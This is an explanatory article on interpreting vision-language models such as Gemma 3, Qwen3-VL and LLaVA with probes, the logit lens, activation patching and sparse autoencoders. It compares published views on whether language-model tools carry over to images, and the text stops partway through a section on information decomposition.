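# Interpreting vision-language models as they run and as they train, and what limits the tools

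## How vision-language models work and how researchers look inside them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and generates text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read figures off charts and scanned forms, and write captions. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, which turns pixels into lists of numbers, with a language model, which continues text. These two networks are first trained separately, and a smaller trained component, the connector, converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the most common design for models that generate text from images.

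Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it. In a VLM, that computation differs between images, shifts while the model writes its answer, and changes with each stage of training. The term "dynamic interpretability" has no settled definition, but it can cover both change while a model runs and change while it trains. Following one question through one model makes both easier to picture.

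### From a photograph to an answer

Gemma 3 4B is a model of about four billion parameters whose weights Google has released for anyone to download. In this example, it receives an image of a street with a bus, followed by a question about the bus's colour.

A preprocessing step first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder, a 417-million-parameter network called SigLIP, divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for the bus door also contains some information about the rest of the street. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 by 16 grid, and a linear projection maps each of the 256 averaged vectors to 2,560 numbers, the width of the language model. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, and each corresponds to a square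 of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized picture. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this configuration, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026), which modifies the model to run on fewer visual tokens, gives more detail.

The question becomes tokens too, each a word or a piece of one with its own learned vector. The language model therefore receives a single sequence: 256 vectors from the image, then a dozen or so from the text. It passes them through 34 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts write their results in the same way:

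$$y = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{post}}\big(f(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{pre}}(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, $f$ is the attention or MLP computation, and RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. Because of the "$x\,+$", a layer adds to the vector and leaves the old content in the sum, so something that layer 3 wrote can still be there at layer 30. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and nearly every tool below reads from it or writes to it.

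Attention works through three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d} + M_{iu}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Position $i$ then receives the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. The mask $M_{ij}$ is 0 where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is not. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned queries. Gemma 3 4B has eight per layer. (Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, a study of the same model, give 34 heads, which looks like a slip for the number of layers.)

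Gemma's attention mask lets visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, while text tokens attend only to earlier tokens. No visual token can attend to a question that comes after it. So when the image comes first, the question doesn't affect the states at the 256 visual positions in any of the 34 layers. All computation specific to the question happens at the text positions.

The layers also differ in how far back they can attend. Layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 attend to the whole sequence, while the other 29 use a window of 1,024 tokens. Once an answer runs more than about a thousand tokens past the image, only those five layers can attend to the image directly.

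To produce a word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of roughly 262,000 vocabulary entries. This gives each entry a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. During the first pass it caches the keys and values of every position, so each later step computes only one new position, which attends to the cache, and the model doesn't have to process the image again. The image's keys and values stay fixed through the whole answer, but the query changes at each step, and attention is divided between the image and a growing stretch of text.

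Other models do this differently. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-VL*, introduced dynamic resolution to Alibaba's Qwen series, so that a larger image yields more visual tokens. The earlier Qwen-VL had resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels and compressed it into a fixed number of tokens, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). *VTCBench* (2025) gives the count for the later Qwen3-VL as height times width divided by 1,024, because patches measure 16 by 16 pixels and the connector merges them four at a time. Gemma's 896 by 896 image would produce 784 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL, whose patches are smaller. *ERASE* (2026) puts the count for a 4K image at around 16,000. Gemma 3's count can vary too, because an optional routine cuts awkwardly shaped or detailed pictures into crops and encodes each one separately. Its successor lets users cap the count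 at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the 12-billion-parameter version replaces the image encoder with a single matrix multiplication on raw patches. Because of these differences, a finding about "visual token 130" in one model may have no counterpart in another.

Some models feed the image into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which supplies the ordinary visual tokens and also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the residual stream at the first three language-model layers (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) found that models with this design can differ in which entry their answers depend on. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red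 to blue, fed the edited version to only the main entry (the ordinary visual tokens) or only the later ones, and asked the model for the object's colour, over 128 such edits. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entries carried the edit, and 5% when only the main one did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the main entry changed 65–74% of answers and editing the later entries changed none.

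### What each stage of training changes

The image encoder and the language model are usually trained separately at first. The encoder learns to match pictures with their captions, and the language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. *SigLIP 2* (2025) calls joining a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model the common paradigm, and Qwen3-VL is a clear example of it.

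In the first stage, alignment, Qwen Team trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition data. The vision encoder and language model were frozen, so the connector had to learn to produce vectors that the existing language model could already use. Qwen Team then unfroze everything and trained on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, then another trillion with longer sequences, then 100 billion with sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

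Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant, starting with visual instruction tuning, in which they fine-tune it on example conversations about images so that it answers the question instead of only describing the scene. Reinforcement learning normally comes last. The model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For Gemma 3, the rewards included models of human preference, the results of running code, and checks against known answers to mathematics problems. Both teams also used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a stronger one.

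Model families differ in which parts are trained at each stage. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the first Qwen-VL's encoder and connector were trained in the first stage, the language model was added in the second, and the encoder was frozen for the final chat tuning. Google DeepMind first tuned Gemma 3's encoder on visual assistant tasks, then kept it frozen throughout Gemma 3's training and computed its outputs in advance. Any change in how Gemma 3 handles images during this training must therefore lie in the projection or the language model. The language model's pretraining also included images (4 trillion tokens in all for the 4B version), so Gemma 3 has no clean "before vision" model for comparison, as Qwen3-VL does in Qwen3.

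### Four directions of variation

The processing inside a VLM can vary with layer depth, input, generation step and training time. Depth is the easiest to study because a single run passes through all 34 layers, so recording one run captures the whole sequence. Most published accounts of "stages of processing" in VLMs describe changes across depth.

A study of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training) and a few inputs can entirely miss variation in the other three directions. Du and colleagues give an example for inputs. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B later-entry features showing stripes in the wrong orientation. These conflicting features switched 20% of answers when the image at the main entry was clean and 81% when it was mildly blurred. The same blur without the conflict caused no errors. The balance between the two routes had shifted substantially, but a researcher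 who measured only accuracy, or tested only clean images, would have missed the shift.

Generation steps get less attention than they should, because many experiments score a single next token. This works for a question about the colour of a bus, but it doesn't show whether the four-hundredth word of an explanation depends on the image in the same way as the first. To study how a model changes during training, a researcher needs several checkpoints and a way to compare them, which is called model diffing.

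### Probing and the logit lens

The oldest tool is the probe. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and trains a small classifier to predict some property from $h$. The classifier is typically linear, of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, and the model's own weights stay fixed. If a linear classifier correctly predicts the colour of the bus in pictures it was not trained on, then colour is linearly readable from that layer.

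A successful probe supports only a fairly weak conclusion, because a model may encode information without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of these methods, makes this standard objection. The objection is stronger for images than for text. Colour is already present in the pixels, and a residual stream preserves much of what enters it, so high probe accuracy at layer 10 may show only that earlier layers have not removed the colour. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the property may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate. Probes also need labelled examples and a new classifier for each property and layer, which Lin and colleagues consider the method's main drawback.

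The logit lens needs no labels. It takes the unembedding matrix $U$, which the model applies only after its last layer, and applies it early, to the state $h_l$ at layer $l$:

$$p(v \mid h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_l)_v$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary entries $v$. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to visual tokens to find which words the model associates with each patch. When "bus" ranks first at the patches where the bus is, the state there points in the direction the model uses for writing "bus". This geometric alignment is interesting because developers do not normally train a model to predict any word at an image position, but it does not show that the model's answer depends on those patches.

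The logit lens also misses meaningful content. It assumes that middle layers already use the last layer's coordinate system, and it returns meaningless output where they don't. *LatentLens* (2026) compared it with a method that finds the text representations closest to a visual token, rather than the closest vocabulary entries. For one image patch, the new method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". The new method found meaningful descriptions at all layers, while the logit lens often returned word fragments, punctuation or unrelated foreign tokens. Unreadable output from the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that a visual token is meaningless.

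### Activation patching and attention knockout

To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change something. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that give different answers, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean run's answer. Noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace were necessary for that answer.

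Suppose the clean photograph shows a red bus and the corrupted one is the same photograph with the bus recoloured blue. The measure is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Run | What the researcher copies in | "Red" minus "blue" | Share of the gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | nothing | +4.0 | |
| Blue bus | nothing | −2.0 | |
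| Blue bus (denoising) | bus tokens, layer 5 | +3.4 | 90% |
| Blue bus (denoising) | last position, layer 5 | −2.0 | 0% |
| Blue bus (denoising) | bus tokens, layer 25 | −1.7 | 5% |
| Blue bus (denoising) | last position, layer 25 | +3.7 | 95% |
| Blue bus (denoising) | output of head A | +3.1 | 85% |
| Red bus (noising) | output of head A | +3.7 | 5% |
| Red bus (noising) | output of head B | +3.7 | 5% |
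| Red bus (noising) | outputs of heads A and B | −1.4 | 90% |

The two unpatched runs differ by 6 points. Copying the red-bus visual tokens into the blue-bus run at layer 5 moves the score from −2.0 to +3.4, which is 5.4 of those 6 points, or 90%. Dividing by the original gap is common practice, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for the related study of reward models, does it too. At layer 25, copying the same tokens has little effect, while copying the last position closes nearly all of the gap. Between the two layers, information about the colour has moved from the visual tokens to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

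Copying head A into the blue-bus run restores most of the answer by itself, but removing it from the red-bus run makes almost no difference, because head B also carries the colour. A researcher who only did noising would conclude that neither head matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares this to logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough, so denoising finds them and noising one at a time does not. The reverse holds in an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a toy AND circuit that completes the phrase "Nobel Peace". Noising flags an attention head, a neuron and the embeddings of the two words, while denoising flags only the neuron.

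Real VLMs may have this kind of redundancy. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to delete 80% of its visual tokens after the fifth layer, and the model still kept at least 90% of its unpruned score on questions about charts and about text in scenes. The fine-tuning may have created some of that redundancy. Even so, it would not be surprising if an experiment that noises one visual token at a time found no effect.

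A strong patching result supports a causal claim about the two inputs, the measure and the component tested, but does not establish how far that claim generalises. Its interpretation also depends heavily on the choice of corrupted input. Recolouring a bus isolates the effect of colour, whereas covering the bus with random noise destroys colour, shape and texture together. In Gemma 3, if the two prompts share an image and differ only in a question that follows it, the activations at the visual positions are identical, so patching them has no effect, however important the image is.

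A patch can also push the model into a state that no real input produces. *reward-lens* warns that setting activations to zero does this, and it is the plainest case. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler case, in which a researcher patches a single direction within an activation rather than the whole activation. The direction may combine a part that tracks the concept but has no effect downstream with a part that can have an effect but is normally inactive. Patching along this direction activates the second part, so the output changes as hoped and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model ordinarily uses this mechanism. Testing many patches also takes a lot of compute, since each needs its own run. The usual solution is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

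Attention knockout blocks attention between positions rather than directly changing the content they hold. The researcher sets $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for chosen pairs of positions in chosen layers, for example to stop the last position from attending to any of the 256 visual tokens in layers 10 to 20, and measures how much worse the answer gets. A large decline shows that the direct route through those layers matters for those inputs. The image may still matter when the decline is small, because its content may already have reached the question tokens, where the last position can collect it. The softmax also redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining positions, so the intervention strengthens some connections as well as removing others.

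*Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reports a disagreement about LLaVA, an earlier open VLM, that depends on this kind of evidence. Basu and colleagues traced visual information to the first four layers and concluded that the model then gathers a summary in the final visual tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked the attention that such a summary would need and found minimal impact. This is evidence that the summary isn't necessary, but it is weaker evidence that the summary doesn't exist, because the model could also be using other routes. Noising head A alone told us little for the same reason.

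### Sparse autoencoders

All of these tools require the researcher to say in advance what to look for, or at least where. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to produce the list of concepts from the activations themselves. The motivation is that a single coordinate of the residual stream tends to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger learned dictionary:

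$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes $z$, a long list of feature activations that are mostly zero. The decoder rebuilds the original from the few that are not, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Yang and colleagues do this with $k$ set to 48 in their transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates an MLP layer instead of reconstructing an activation.

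The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the data. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time. At 0.2, a fifth of the variation has gone missing, and the number gives no hint whether that fifth was noise or the part that decided the answer. In a VLM the averaging needs watching too. With 256 visual tokens and a ten-word question, a pooled FVU mostly measures how well the SAE reconstructs the picture, and the single position that produces the answer could be badly off without moving the figure much.

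*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trains SAEs on the image encoders of the open models Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The statement in *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* that nobody has yet applied SAEs to VLMs is therefore out of date.

If a researcher finds a feature that fires on buses and little else, the activations contain a direction that correlates with buses in the data examined. The name "bus feature" is a hypothesis based on the images that activate the feature most, and it may not fit the weaker activations that nobody looked at. To learn whether the model actually uses the feature, the researcher has to intervene by turning it up or down and checking whether the model's answer about the bus changes.

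## Three views of what it takes to understand these models

Researchers developed most of these tools on text-only language models, and they disagree about how well the tools work on models that also process images. Lin and colleagues think the tools carry over with moderate adjustment. Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* (published with ICLR 2025), think the field studies too few models at too few moments, and want researchers to follow a model through its training. Agarwal, in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025), wants researchers to stop relying on tools built for a single kind of input.

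### Carrying the tools over from language models

In their survey, Lin and colleagues cover VLMs that generate text, models such as CLIP that score how well a caption fits an image, and diffusion models that generate images from text. They argue that language-model methods extend to all three, "particularly when treating visual and textual inputs similarly".

This works in a VLM like Gemma 3 because visual tokens pass through the same layers as text tokens. Code that patches position 40 at layer 12 runs unchanged whether that position holds a word or part of an image.

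Code that runs can still produce meaningless results, so the argument also depends on evidence that the language model's internal coordinates mean something at image positions. *LatentLens* provides some evidence of this. Its main experiments joined three language models to three image encoders and trained only the connector between each pair, leaving the language models frozen. Any match between visual tokens and text representations therefore had to come from the connector, which mapped the image into a space that already existed.

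Across 15 VLMs and all the layers examined, the method gave a fitting description for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input embeddings. The standard was lenient, since GPT-5 passed a token if one of its five nearest words described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. But GPT-5 judged all three methods, so the gap between them is still informative. Visual tokens entering the language model were most similar to text representations from its middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. The method is a good example of a moderate adjustment because the researchers kept the idea of comparing a token with known text but changed which text vectors they compared it with.

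How much adjustment a tool needs seems to depend on the model. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applies SAEs for language-model features to visual tokens, layer by layer. It checks whether the SAE reconstructs the tokens well, uses about as few features as it does for text, and has descriptions for its strongest features that match something in the picture. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kinds of measure. It finds that visual tokens start far from the text features and converge only in deeper layers in some language models but not all, contrary to an earlier belief.

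*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) extracts directions from short sentences about spatial relations, counts, attributes and entities, and reports that steering a model with them can help it understand images. This intervention is further evidence that the model keeps visual and textual concepts in related places.

Lin and colleagues claim that the tools carry over from text-only models, but not that the findings do. In text-only models, the upper layers mostly encode abstract meaning. Probing studies of multimodal models suggest that the middle layers best capture how image and text relate, while the upper layers often emphasise local details or favour the text. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues also considered the extraction of whole task-specific circuits an open problem and SAEs unproven as a means of control, and they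 noted that multimodal interpretability had no shared benchmark. Their thesis is therefore much stronger for reading and changing individual activations than for explaining a complete computation. Some of their evidence also comes from CLIP and diffusion models, which have no shared stream of visual and text tokens inside a language model, so the structural argument does not apply to them.

### Following a model through its training

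Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy set out five directions for research. They want findings checked across several VLMs, because encoders, connectors and training recipes vary. They want studies of models larger than the usual 2 to 7 billion parameters, since larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack. They ask for tools designed around vision and tested on tasks that a text-only model could not easily solve, and they want researchers to apply the tools at several checkpoints. Finally, they want researchers to use detailed findings to help explain larger puzzles, such as why VLMs struggle to classify images when their encoders do it well.

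Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy make their request about checkpoints because these models are trained in stages, during which new abilities may appear abruptly. If a head in the finished model moves the colour of the bus to the last position, it may have moved facts between words long before the model was trained on images, or it may have learned this role during visual training. We can't tell which from the finished weights alone. They compare the problem to experiments on people who gain sight after blindness. By "dynamic" they mean change over training, so their request doesn't cover how a model's use of the image shifts during one long answer, although the same complaint about snapshots applies there.

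The need extends beyond VLMs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) end *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the whole field, by asking for better ways to understand how mechanisms evolve during training.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims that are easy to confuse in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Longitudinal analysis aims to explain how and why a mechanism forms, changes or disappears during training. Researchers can also use the training history as evidence about the model itself, for instance to decide between two explanations of how it works.

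Their case study of induction heads illustrates both. These attention heads help a model continue repeated patterns, for example by predicting "C" after "A B C A B". Olsson and colleagues tracked how much a language model gained from a longer context, using the prediction loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The gain appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. This timing describes how the mechanism developed but doesn't establish that it caused the gain, so they also altered the architecture to let the circuit form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This gave evidence that the circuit's formation produced the ability, whereas removing a head from a finished model could only have shown that the finished model needs it.

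Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. An explanation that is correct for one checkpoint may therefore name the wrong attention heads for a later one, even if the model gives identical answers.

However, following a model through training takes more than rerunning the same script on each checkpoint. Different checkpoints may represent the same information in different coordinates, in which case a probe or SAE trained on one works less well on another. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is also retrospective, because researchers study the completed mechanism and then search earlier checkpoints for its beginnings. Most of the examples come from text-only models or small synthetic tasks, so they are a good reason to do this research on VLMs but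 weak evidence of what researchers will find.

### The case against carrying the tools over

Agarwal writes about multimodal models in general, including those that take audio or graphs. In one of his examples, a medical model reads a chest X-ray and a clinical note and diagnoses pneumonia. A standard image method highlights the lungs, and a standard text method highlights "cough". A model that ignored the X-ray could produce the same pair of sensible-looking explanations as a model that combined the two sources.

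What they leave out is the interaction between image and text. *MultiSHAP* (2025) measures it with the Shapley interaction index, a quantity from game theory. For an image patch $p$, a word $w$ and a set $S$ of other inputs left visible, the index averages the following difference over choices of $S$:

$$f(S\cup\{p,w\}) - f(S\cup\{p\}) - f(S\cup\{w\}) + f(S)$$

In an invented example with a single choice of $S$, suppose the score for "pneumonia" is 0.1 with neither input, 0.2 with either alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction is then 0.6. If the word alone gives 0.9 and the patch never adds anything, the interaction is 0. The method doesn't use the model's weights, so it can identify pairs that matter together but can't explain how the model combines them.

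Agarwal raises three objections to tools that do look inside the model. Different encoders have no units in common, such as neurons or heads, that a researcher could compare. Layers that fuse the inputs entangle them, so changing one input has unpredictable effects on the joint representation. And influence between modalities travels along "distributed, non-modular pathways", so nothing corresponds to a circuit. The last objection matters most, because more computing power would not resolve it. If thousands of components each contribute a little, a researcher could patch them all and still have no explanation much shorter than the model.

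The objection about encoders is weaker for the common VLM design, in which a single language model processes everything after the connector. The claim about circuits is empirical, and there is already some evidence against its strongest form. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) agrees that fused streams make the work difficult, but cites automatic methods that isolate subnetworks for particular concepts. Yang and colleagues have since traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B. These findings don't show that such circuits account for most of what a model does with an image, so a weaker version of the objection remains.

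Agarwal supports his argument with a logit-lens demonstration that uses graph tokens instead of images. He trained a model to classify items in Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. The model converts the graph into special tokens and feeds them to Phi-3.5, a language model. In the example shown, the lens readings changed from layer to layer at the text positions but stayed static at the graph positions. He attributes the static readings partly to training, because such models usually learn to predict the next word but not the next graph token.

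The demonstration shows that a text tool can run without error on a new kind of token and return almost nothing useful, but this result doesn't extend to images in general. The main models in *LatentLens* were also trained to predict only the words of captions, not visual tokens. Yet for most of them, the logit lens could interpret few visual tokens in early layers and many more in later ones. The missing training objective therefore can't be the whole explanation.

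Agarwal also argues that SAEs fail to scale to several modalities. On his account, a researcher must either train one per modality and lose the interactions between them, or train one on the combined input, which quickly becomes intractable. Training on the residual stream offers a way around this, because a single SAE can learn from individual image and text token vectors. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this in LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, of which an average of five are active at a time. It stresses the need to balance image and text tokens in the training data, which is close to another of Agarwal's concerns. In a preliminary test on LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the 1% most active features for pictures of an object class with those for text about it, and found overlap in most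 classes examined. Agarwal's criticism about interactions still stands, because a shared feature doesn't explain how the text changes the way the model processes the picture.

Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy had found no SAE work on VLMs, but by April 2025 *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) could cite an application of SAEs to multimodal language models. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) lists five studies of VLMs but still describes the models' representations as "highly entangled".

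In place of the old tools, Agarwal proposes requirements that any multimodal explanation should meet. One of them ties the explanation to the model's dependence on each input. Let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in the output when a neutral substitute, such as a blank image, replaces modality $m$, and $\Delta E_m$ the resulting change in the explanation for that modality. He requires

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m, \qquad \alpha_m > 0,\ \beta_m \ge 0$$

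With a small enough $\beta_m$, this detects an explanation that hides a real dependence on the image, but it misses the pneumonia case. If the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and a heatmap that highlights the lungs passes. Agarwal writes that the explanation should barely change in such a case, but the formula would need an upper bound to enforce this.

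Another requirement is that keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially. Redundancy causes the same problem here as in the patching example. If the note and the X-ray are each enough for the diagnosis, removing the evidence from one changes nothing, even though the model may use both. The last requirement is stability, which means that small changes to either input should barely alter the explanation if they preserve the meaning.

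### What evidence could settle

The three views are largely compatible. Lin and colleagues accept that reading visual embeddings takes new methods, and Liu, Zhang and Yeung-Levy ask for tools built around vision. Agarwal urges the community not to "naively rely only on" single-modality tools, but he doesn't tell it to stop using them, and he uses a circuit traced in a text-only model to illustrate how to test an explanation. A researcher could adapt activation patching to images, test for interactions with the text, and repeat the experiment at several checkpoints without contradicting any of these views.

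The positions are not independent, however, because a study of training needs tools that work at each checkpoint. If the influence between image and text cannot be separated into parts, tracking it over training will produce data that nobody can interpret.

The remaining disagreements come down to questions that experiments can answer:

- **How few components account for an answer?** Researchers can patch in a proposed circuit and measure how much of the gap between two runs it closes. If a few dozen components close most of it on new images, Agarwal is wrong about that task. If the share creeps up as they add hundreds more, he is probably right.
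- **Does the same mechanism serve different inputs?** A circuit for the colour of a bus may fail on a chart, or when the colour appears in a sentence. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) takes up the comparison between modalities.
- **Does the mechanism hold through a long answer?** Researchers can repeat the same patch at later words and check whether the same components still matter.
- **Does it survive the next stage of training?** Researchers can take a circuit found before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning and test it again afterwards.
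- **Do the results hold in larger models?** Work has begun to move past the 2-to-7-billion range, as with the experiments by Du and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-32B, but swapping image features between entry points takes far less machinery than tracing a full circuit.

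## Whether the same mechanism serves different inputs

Most explanations of VLMs are based on one kind of question about one kind of image, so they may not hold for other questions or images. This became apparent in 2024, when two groups asked LLaVA different kinds of questions and came to different conclusions about how it processes images.

### The 2024 disagreement over LLaVA

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) uses factual questions about images, such as "Which city is this building located in?" for a photograph of Seattle's Space Needle. The model has to recognise the building and then recall a fact about it. The usual test adds noise to the input, then restores layers to find which ones repair the answer. But LLaVA has 576 visual tokens, and adding noise to all of them did so much damage that restoring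 a layer rarely helped.

They therefore left the image alone and changed the question. Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" gave a question that the model could answer without looking. They then copied layer outputs from the original run into the altered one, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{altered}}(\text{Seattle})$$

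The effect was largest for the MLPs in layers 1 to 4. When Basu and colleagues ran the test on LLaVA's language model alone, with text versions of the questions, the test identified layers 4 to 7. They also estimated how much each visual token contributed, through attention, to the phrase "this building", and found that roughly the last 36 visual tokens stood out, in the first attention layer. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the image, but left testing this to later work. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from the phrase to the last position.

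A few months later, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, asked simpler questions, such as "What is on the bed?", about 100 images. They first found that the relevant information is in the visual tokens at the object's location. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours (about 33 tokens in a typical image) with an average token made 87% of correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens made none wrong.

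They then used attention knockout on windows of about ten layers. Cutting the path from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but reduced performance to 82% of normal in layers 15 to 24. To test whether the model summarises the image in the last row of visual tokens, they stopped that row from attending to the rest of the image. Performance stayed at 100% of normal, even when they did this in every layer at once.

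The two groups asked different kinds of questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. "What is on the bed?" requires recognition and no stored fact, so answering it should depend little on whatever the early MLPs contribute to a question about Seattle. Basu and colleagues' results also varied with the question. When a question about a film director also specified a year, the effect spread from the early layers into the middle ones. Neo and colleagues limit their conclusion about the summary to object identification for this reason.

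The interventions could also miss different effects. Because the image comes before the question in LLaVA, both runs had identical states at the visual positions. Basu and colleagues' method could therefore detect effects only at text positions, regardless of how much the model computes at the visual ones. Part of the early effect may come from restoring the words "this building", since the runs differed only in wording. Neo and colleagues' main knockout could detect only what the last position collects directly from the image.

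The test for a summary also has a gap. The first attention layer receives visual tokens straight from the connector, before they have attended to anything in the language model. If the last 36 tokens already hold a summary at that point, the image encoder made it, and blocking attention inside the language model cannot remove it. The last 36 tokens also don't quite match the last row of the image, which has only 24 tokens because LLaVA arranges its 576 tokens in a 24 by 24 grid. The encoder could therefore still be producing a summary, though not one specific to the question, which it never receives.

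The accounts agree better about the later layers, since layers 16 and 17 fall inside the window from 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues also found that the model kept 67–82% of its performance when they cut the direct path from the object's tokens in all layers. The information must therefore have taken another path, and one through the question words is an obvious candidate.

The finding about the first layer may be peculiar to LLaVA. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to the image in its first layer, but that Shikra and MiniGPT-4 do not. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the logit lens to LLaVA's visual tokens and finds that meaningful words appear at different depths for different objects. The tokens covering a plate, for example, gave nothing useful until the middle layers, where they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round".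 The paper illustrates this with only three objects, so it doesn't show how much the depth usually varies.

### Splitting an answer's information between image and question

A knockout experiment tests one path at a time. Partial information decomposition (PID) instead measures how much information the image and the question provide about the answer. It splits this information into a part unique to vision, a part unique to language, a redundant part that either source supplies, and a synergistic part that appears only when the two are combined.

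Four invented sets of questions show the difference. In each set two answers are equally likely, so knowing the answer is worth one bit.

| Images in the set | Questions in the set | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| A red bus or a blue bus | Always "What colour is the bus?" | Unique to vision |
| Always the same red bus | "Is the bus red?" or "Is the bus blue?" | Unique to language |
| A red bus or a blue bus | "What colour is this red bus?" or "What colour is this blue bus?", always matching the image | Redundant |
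| A red bus or a blue bus | "Is the bus red?" or "Is the bus blue?", chosen independently of the image | Synergistic |

In the last set, you can tell whether the answer is yes or no only by seeing both the picture and the question.

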